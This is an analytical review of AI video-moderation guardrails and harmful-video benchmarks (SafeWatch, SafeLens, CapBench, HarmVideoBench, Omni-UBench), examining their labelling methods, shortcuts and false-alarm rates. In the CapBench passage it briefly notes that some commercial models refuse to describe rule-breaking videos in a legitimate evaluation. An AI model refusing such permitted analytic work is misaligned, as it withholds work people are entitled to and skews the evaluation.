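Synthetic video cannot yet fully replace real footage. When Chen and colleagues used video generators to make harmful clips for SafeWatch, they discarded 57.3% of the results as unsatisfactory. Those generators date from 2024 or earlier, and current ones would probably do better. *GTA-Crime* (2025) simulates 270 shootings and stabbings in a video game, alongside 262 ordinary scenes. It adjusts the simulated videos' visual features to resemble those of the real footage in UCF-Crime, then trains detectors on both datasets. Every simulated attack falls in the same quarter of its 13-second video, so detectors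 could learn the timing of the attacks instead of what violence looks like.

*UNIVID*, a paper from TikTok's parent company ByteDance, describes collecting real rule-breaking videos as difficult and legally sensitive. The existing dataset UCF-Crime may not be usable in a commercial guardrail, because the American university UNC Charlotte lists it on a website that restricts data to research use unless stated otherwise.

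### Written policies instead of crime classes

UCF-Crime's classes are fixed, but platforms' rules differ and change. SafeWatch deals with this by taking the rules as part of its input. It processes a video in four steps:

1. A small network divides the video into events, and SafeWatch takes one frame from each.
2. SafeWatch encodes each written policy separately and gives all of them the same position in the input. In the model it builds on, InternVL2-8B, policies near the start of the list received more attention than later ones, whatever the video showed.
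3. For each policy, it keeps the parts of the frames that are most relevant and drops the rest.
4. It writes a description of the video, a yes or no for every policy, and an explanation.

This design lets SafeWatch handle road accidents properly. Its ordinary policies don't require it to flag a car crash. When Chen and colleagues added a line banning "accidents, car crashes, or other dangerous events", a crash became a violation. In UCF-Crime, the same crash is labeled an anomaly whatever the platform's rules are.

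SafeWatch does not follow policy changes perfectly. Its average accuracy fell from about 72% to 64.5% when Chen and colleagues changed each policy to allow one subcategory that it normally bans. The accuracy of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, fell less, from about 44% to 41.7%.

The policies also cover far more than crime. Chen and colleagues' SafeWatch-Bench, a dataset of two million videos for training and testing, includes pornography, bullying, deepfakes and self-harm. About 1,000 of its videos show robbery or burglary, and about 1,000 show shoplifting or stealing. A video can break several rules at once, so an armed robbery can count as both violence and illegal activity.

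The published example policy for sexual content lists exceptions, such as art and breastfeeding, but the examples for violence and illegal activities list none, even for news, education or evidence. Like crime classes, these two policies don't distinguish videos by purpose. The shopkeeper's appeal for help in identifying a robber would break the same rule as a clip that celebrates the robber. A platform could add an exception, but the guardrail would then need to process the text of the shopkeeper's post as well as the video.

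### How models labelled SafeWatch-Bench

Two million videos were too many to label by hand, so Chen and colleagues used AI models for most of the work. One model proposes labels and an explanation for each event in a video. Other models support or oppose the proposal, and GPT-4o checks whether most of them agree. If they do not, GPT-4o revises the proposal and the review starts again.

In one example, the first model describes a dog in a cart that keeps bumping into a wall. Another model instead identifies the "dog" as a person in a wheelchair. GPT-4o eventually correctly classifies the video as elder abuse.

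Human reviewers then checked a sample from each batch of 64 videos. They rejected 448 of 3,247 batches (13.8%), and the models labelled those again. Chen and colleagues discarded the 106 batches that reviewers rejected a second time. The checks covered about 200,000 videos, and the test set of 1,420 comes from that group. Because reviewers checked only a sample of each batch, a video in an accepted batch may still have a wrong label.

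The labellers were not independent of the guardrail either. InternVL2-8B was one of the six models in the discussions, and Chen and colleagues also trained it to become SafeWatch. If it tends to misread some kind of scene, the mistake could enter both the labels and the guardrail.

To find difficult harmless videos, Chen and colleagues searched platforms with stricter moderation, such as TikTok and YouTube, and treated the videos as harmless because of that moderation. Many of the harmful videos come from pornography and gore sites. A guardrail could therefore raise its score by recognising a site's typical picture quality or editing style, much as anomaly detectors respond to greyscale footage.

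#### What SafeLens found

*SafeLens* provides an outside check on these labels. Its developers looked through a random selection of SafeWatch-Bench videos, found several with wrong labels, and built a filter to remove unhelpful training examples. They first trained a small model on the data. Then they compared each training video *i* with each validation video *j* by computing

influence = (gradient of the loss on *i*) · (gradient of the loss on *j*).

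A video's gradient is the direction in which changing the model's settings would increase its error on that video. If two videos have similar gradients, learning from one also reduces the error on the other, so its influence is positive. The developers kept a training video only if its average influence was positive on validation videos in the same category and not negative on all validation videos combined.

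The filter kept 48,000 of the roughly 121,000 videos it examined, or about 40%. The paper describes them as 2.4% of the original data, which makes the labels look worse than they are, because the filter examined only the 6.05% of SafeWatch-Bench that is public. The videos it dropped were not necessarily mislabelled, since a correctly labelled video can be redundant or too unusual to help a small model. The filter also depends on the validation labels being right, and those came from the same labelling process.

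The developers then used the filtered data to train their own guardrail. It has a fast classifier for clear cases and passes a video to a slower reasoning model when the classifier's confidence is below 90%. The table shows accuracy by category on the AI-generated part of SafeWatch's test set.

| Category | SafeLens | SafeWatch | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual | 92.3% | 88.0% | 94.0% | 86.8% |
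| Abuse | 62.3% | 30.4% | 28.3% | 22.5% |
| Violence | 65.7% | 71.1% | 84.1% | 73.1% |
| Misinformation | 76.4% | 50.2% | 16.4% | 25.3% |
| Illegal activities | 70.5% | 23.1% | 52.6% | 51.3% |
| Extreme content | 89.8% | 62.9% | 47.6% | 64.6% |
| Safe | 79.5% | 90.8% | 90.8% | 88.5% |
| Average | 76.7% | 59.5% | 59.1% | 58.9% |

Violence is one of the easiest categories for the general-purpose models, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, while misinformation and abuse are much harder. A test made only of violent footage would therefore overstate how well they screen video. It would also rank the guardrails differently, because SafeLens has the best average but the lowest score on violence.

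SafeLens also misclassifies about one in five safe videos, compared with one in eleven for SafeWatch and GPT-5.4. Safe videos count for only a seventh of the average, so a platform where nearly all videos are safe might prefer a model with a lower average.

### Rules that protect viewers

Crime classes and content rules can conflict because they have different purposes. Sultani and colleagues chose classes for their effect on public safety, whereas film ratings are based on how a scene might affect the viewer. VSD2014 and the later VidHarm dataset also focus on the viewer. VSD2014 defines violence by what an eight-year-old should not see, and VidHarm uses professional ratings of film trailers.

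Harmful content and crime can be very different. Chen and colleagues' policy for children's content bans fantasy violence, screaming, smashed objects and fast repetitive motion, none of which has to involve a crime. Few parents would mind a child seeing quiet shoplifting, even though it is a crime.

Platforms also have to deal with dangerous behaviour that people copy from each other. *UNIVID* mentions "hot water pouring challenges" and gives three men riding together on a motorcycle as an example of a violation. Neither has an obvious category in UCF-Crime, although the motorcycle ride would if it ended in a crash.

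ByteDance built its own test, CapBench, from 17,210 videos, of which 11,476 break a rule. The tested model describes each video rather than labeling it. People corrected a reference description for every video, and Gemini 2.5 Pro split it into separate events, including any that make the video break a rule. Gemini then checked how many of those events also appeared in the tested model's description.

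Gemini's descriptions covered 55.1% of the rule-breaking events, ByteDance's 7-billion-parameter model covered 54.3%, and GPT-4.1 covered 36.1%, partly because some commercial models refuse to describe such videos. Gemini also scored the descriptions, including its own, which weakens the comparison. The scores measure whether a model mentions the important event, not whether it would remove the video. A model could describe the three men on the motorcycle perfectly without recognizing that the video breaks ByteDance's rules.

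### Harm that no single frame shows

Both crime datasets label events visible on screen, but some harmful videos show no harmful event. For example, a video might make a racist comparison by cutting from a street full of immigrants to a swarm of rats, even though each shot is harmless on its own.

In *Distributed Implicit Harm*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) define a video as having this kind of harm when every part is harmless by itself but some combination of the parts is harmful. The parts can be successive scenes, or the picture and the sound. They used AI models to plan such videos and video generators to produce them, along with harmless videos on the same sensitive themes. After people checked every video, 9,725 remained.

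To test whether the harm depended on the combination, the researchers showed 144 videos to 20 participants. One group watched whole videos, and another saw only the separate parts in shuffled order. For harmful videos made of successive scenes, the first group found something harmful in 96.25% and the second in 2.5%. Results for real videos from social media were similar, at 93.75% and 6.25%.

Current models miss most of these videos. On the scene-based ones, Gemini 3.1 Pro detected 17.9% of the harmful videos without guidance and 44.3% when given a list of harm categories. GPT-5.4 detected 11.2% without the list and 14.5% with it. Both models let through at least 97% of the harmless videos.

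The scores for violence can be roughly compared with the SafeLens results. GPT-5.4 correctly classified 84.1% of SafeWatch's generated violent videos, but in a separate test it detected at most 20% of videos that only implied violence. The tests used different prompts and videos, but the wide gap still suggests that recognising visible violence is not enough.

Checking frames one at a time, as Zhu and colleagues did with several guardrails, would make the problem worse, because if every frame is harmless, that method can catch the video only by mistake. However, Wang, Zhu and colleagues raised the detection rate of their best models by more than 60 percentage points by training them on similar videos, without increasing mistakes on harmless ones.

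#### Three levels of understanding

*HarmVideoBench* (Wu, Kang and colleagues, 2026) tests a model's perception of harmful video separately from its understanding. It has three multiple-choice questions about each of 1,379 harmful videos, 4,137 in all. The first question is about evidence that anyone can see or hear, such as an assault. The second is about the video's message, for instance whether mocking narration is meant to humiliate someone. The third needs outside knowledge, such as what a gesture means in a particular community.

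The table shows accuracy for four of the 19 models and for people. Guessing would give about 25%.

| | Visible or audible evidence | Meaning within the video | Knowledge from outside it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.0% | 84.6% | 65.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 95.4% | 83.4% | 63.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 94.7% | 82.9% | 63.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 73.3% | 63.7% | 48.1% |
| People | 98.9% | 97.5% | 96.2% |

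UCF-Crime and XD-Violence mostly test the first level, where the best models score within about three points of people. At the third level, the best models score 30 points below people, who do almost as well there as at the first level. The people tested were four trained annotators who knew the benchmark's rules, so ordinary viewers might do worse.

The model Qwen2.5-VL-72B drafted the questions. Human annotators kept 77% of them and substantially rewrote 44% of those they kept. The test has no harmless videos, so it can't show whether a model that explains harm well also flags harmless videos as harmful. The multiple-choice questions also reveal that there is something to explain, which a moderator reviewing a new upload doesn't know.

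### Leaving harmless video alone

*Omni-UBench* combines three kinds of result. Safety measures how well a guardrail catches harmful input, usefulness how often it lets ordinary input through, and reliability how rarely it reacts to suspicious wording or empty files. Wang, Chen and colleagues score each out of 100 and combine them with a geometric mean:

balanced score = (safety × usefulness × reliability)^(1/3).

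This formula lowers the score of a guardrail that flags almost everything. Qwen2.5-Omni-3B scores 80.3 for safety but only 34.5 for usefulness and 12.2 for reliability. Its balanced score is 32.3, while an ordinary average of the three would be 42.3.

GuardReasoner-Omni, a guardrail that Zhu and colleagues trained partly on UCF-Crime and XD-Violence, shows why usefulness matters. Its larger version has an F1 of 0.97 on SafeWatch's videos, the best of any model tested, but it lets through only 53% of ordinary questions about ordinary videos. The smaller version lets through 41%. Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, the model Zhu and colleagues used to build the larger version, lets through 96%.

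The larger version passes 99% of harmless written questions and never flags a blank video, so something about ordinary footage seems to trigger false alarms. It may have learned from the crime datasets that videos are often harmful, but those datasets are a small part of its training data, and nobody has isolated their effect.

False alarms matter more on a platform than in these tests because most uploads are harmless. On UCF-Crime, where nearly half of the videos are anomalous, the larger GuardReasoner-Omni caught 133 of 140 anomalous videos and flagged 23 of 150 normal ones, so 85% of its flags were correct. In ByteDance's simulations, its system acted against about 1.4% of videos. If 1.4% of 100,000 uploads broke the rules, a guardrail with GuardReasoner-Omni's error rates would catch 1,330 of the 1,400 harmful uploads but also flag about 15,100 harmless ones, so only 8% of its flags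 would be correct.

### Validity of the newer tests

The newer tests cover more kinds of harm than the crime datasets, but each has weaknesses in its labels or its choice of videos. Models helped produce the labels or questions for all of the newer tests.

| Test | Who produced the labels or questions | Main gap in coverage | Possible shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeWatch-Bench | Models, with people checking samples | Exceptions for news and evidence | Harmful and harmless videos often come from different sites |
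| CapBench | People corrected descriptions, and Gemini split them into events | Rules of other platforms | Descriptions in a style that Gemini favours |
| HarmVideoBench | A model drafted questions, and people reviewed them | Harmless videos | Ruling out implausible answers |
| *Distributed Implicit Harm* | Models planned the videos, and people checked them | Openly harmful videos | Plots that AI models typically write |
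| Omni-UBench | Earlier datasets, or votes by four models with some human correction | Harmless videos without a question | Harmful and harmless videos come from different datasets |

*Distributed Implicit Harm* protects best against shortcuts because the same process made both its harmful and its harmless videos, so a model cannot separate them by the look of a particular generator. A model might still learn how AI tends to write harmful stories, which is one reason the researchers also tested models on 178 harmful and 122 harmless videos from social media.

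Omni-UBench's written definition counts an input as unsafe if the user asks for harmful content or for help with dangerous behaviour. But its 1,315 videos from SafeWatch come without text, so most of them contain no request and the meaning of their labels is unclear. The test therefore mixes content screening with the detection of harmful requests, as *GuardReasoner-Omni* does. When Wang, Chen and colleagues had to relabel visual material, the four voting models worked from text, either an existing description of the harmful intention or a caption by another model, so anything the text left out could not affect their votes.

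### Whether crime footage predicts wider performance

Researchers could test whether training on crime footage helps a guardrail detect other harmful video by training the same guardrail with and without UCF-Crime and XD-Violence, then comparing the results on the newer tests. Neither Chen and colleagues nor Wang, Chen and colleagues report such a comparison, so the available evidence is indirect.

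Chen and colleagues present SafeWatch's high scores on the two crime datasets as a sign that it generalises to new data. However, their list of sources for SafeWatch-Bench includes XD-Violence and DCSASS, and OmniGuard's developers used footage credited to UCF-Crime under the DCSASS name. The test on UCF-Crime was also easier than it appears. The published precision and recall imply that about 86% of the videos in their random split were harmful, so a guardrail that flagged everything would have been about 86% accurate, compared with SafeWatch's 96.4%.

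The same overlap makes it hard to interpret GuardReasoner-Omni's success on SafeWatch's videos. On Omni-SafetyBench, a less familiar set, the larger version catches only 8% of the harmful videos when they come without accompanying text, while Qwen2.5-Omni-7B catches 38% without any guardrail training. These videos present harmful written requests as generated scenes or words on screen, so they differ from crime footage in both appearance and purpose.

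Wang, Chen and colleagues also trained a guardrail from Qwen3-Omni-30B on text, images and sound, but no video. Its detection rate on the same videos rose from 13% to 46%. Part of that gain may come from familiarity, because the training data included 200 written requests from Omni-SafetyBench. Even so, the result shows that a guardrail can get better at detecting harmful video without being trained on crime footage.

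Chen and colleagues' results give a rough indication of whether a good score on crime footage predicts a good score elsewhere. Seven models other than SafeWatch have accuracy scores on both crime datasets and on the real videos in SafeWatch-Bench. The correlations below come from those scores and do not appear in the paper.

| SafeWatch-Bench category | Correlation with UCF-Crime | Correlation with XD-Violence |
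|---|---|---|
| Sexual | 0.62 | 0.79 |
| Abuse | 0.96 | 0.69 |
| Violence | 0.68 | 0.78 |
| Misinformation | −0.15 | −0.03 |
| Illegal activities | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| Extreme content | 0.50 | 0.12 |
| Average of all categories | 0.84 | 0.90 |

Among these models, those that did well on crime footage generally did well at content screening. The relationship is strongest for illegal activities, where the datasets overlap most, and disappears for misinformation. This is better evidence for the crime datasets than the comparison with harmful requests, where the correlations depended on which models were included.

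It is still weak evidence. With only seven models, a correlation of 0.90 has a 95% interval from about 0.46 to 0.99, and some of the crime footage probably appears in SafeWatch-Bench too. The correlation of 0.79 between scores on XD-Violence and sexual content probably arises because some models are better at everything or flag videos more readily, since a shared ability to recognise fights could hardly explain it.

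The seven models' low scores on misinformation are another reason the lack of a relation in that category is uncertain. None scored above 20%, which a guardrail would get by flagging nothing, because harmless videos make up one of the category's five equally weighted groups. The models were all too poor at detecting misinformation for the test to rank them.
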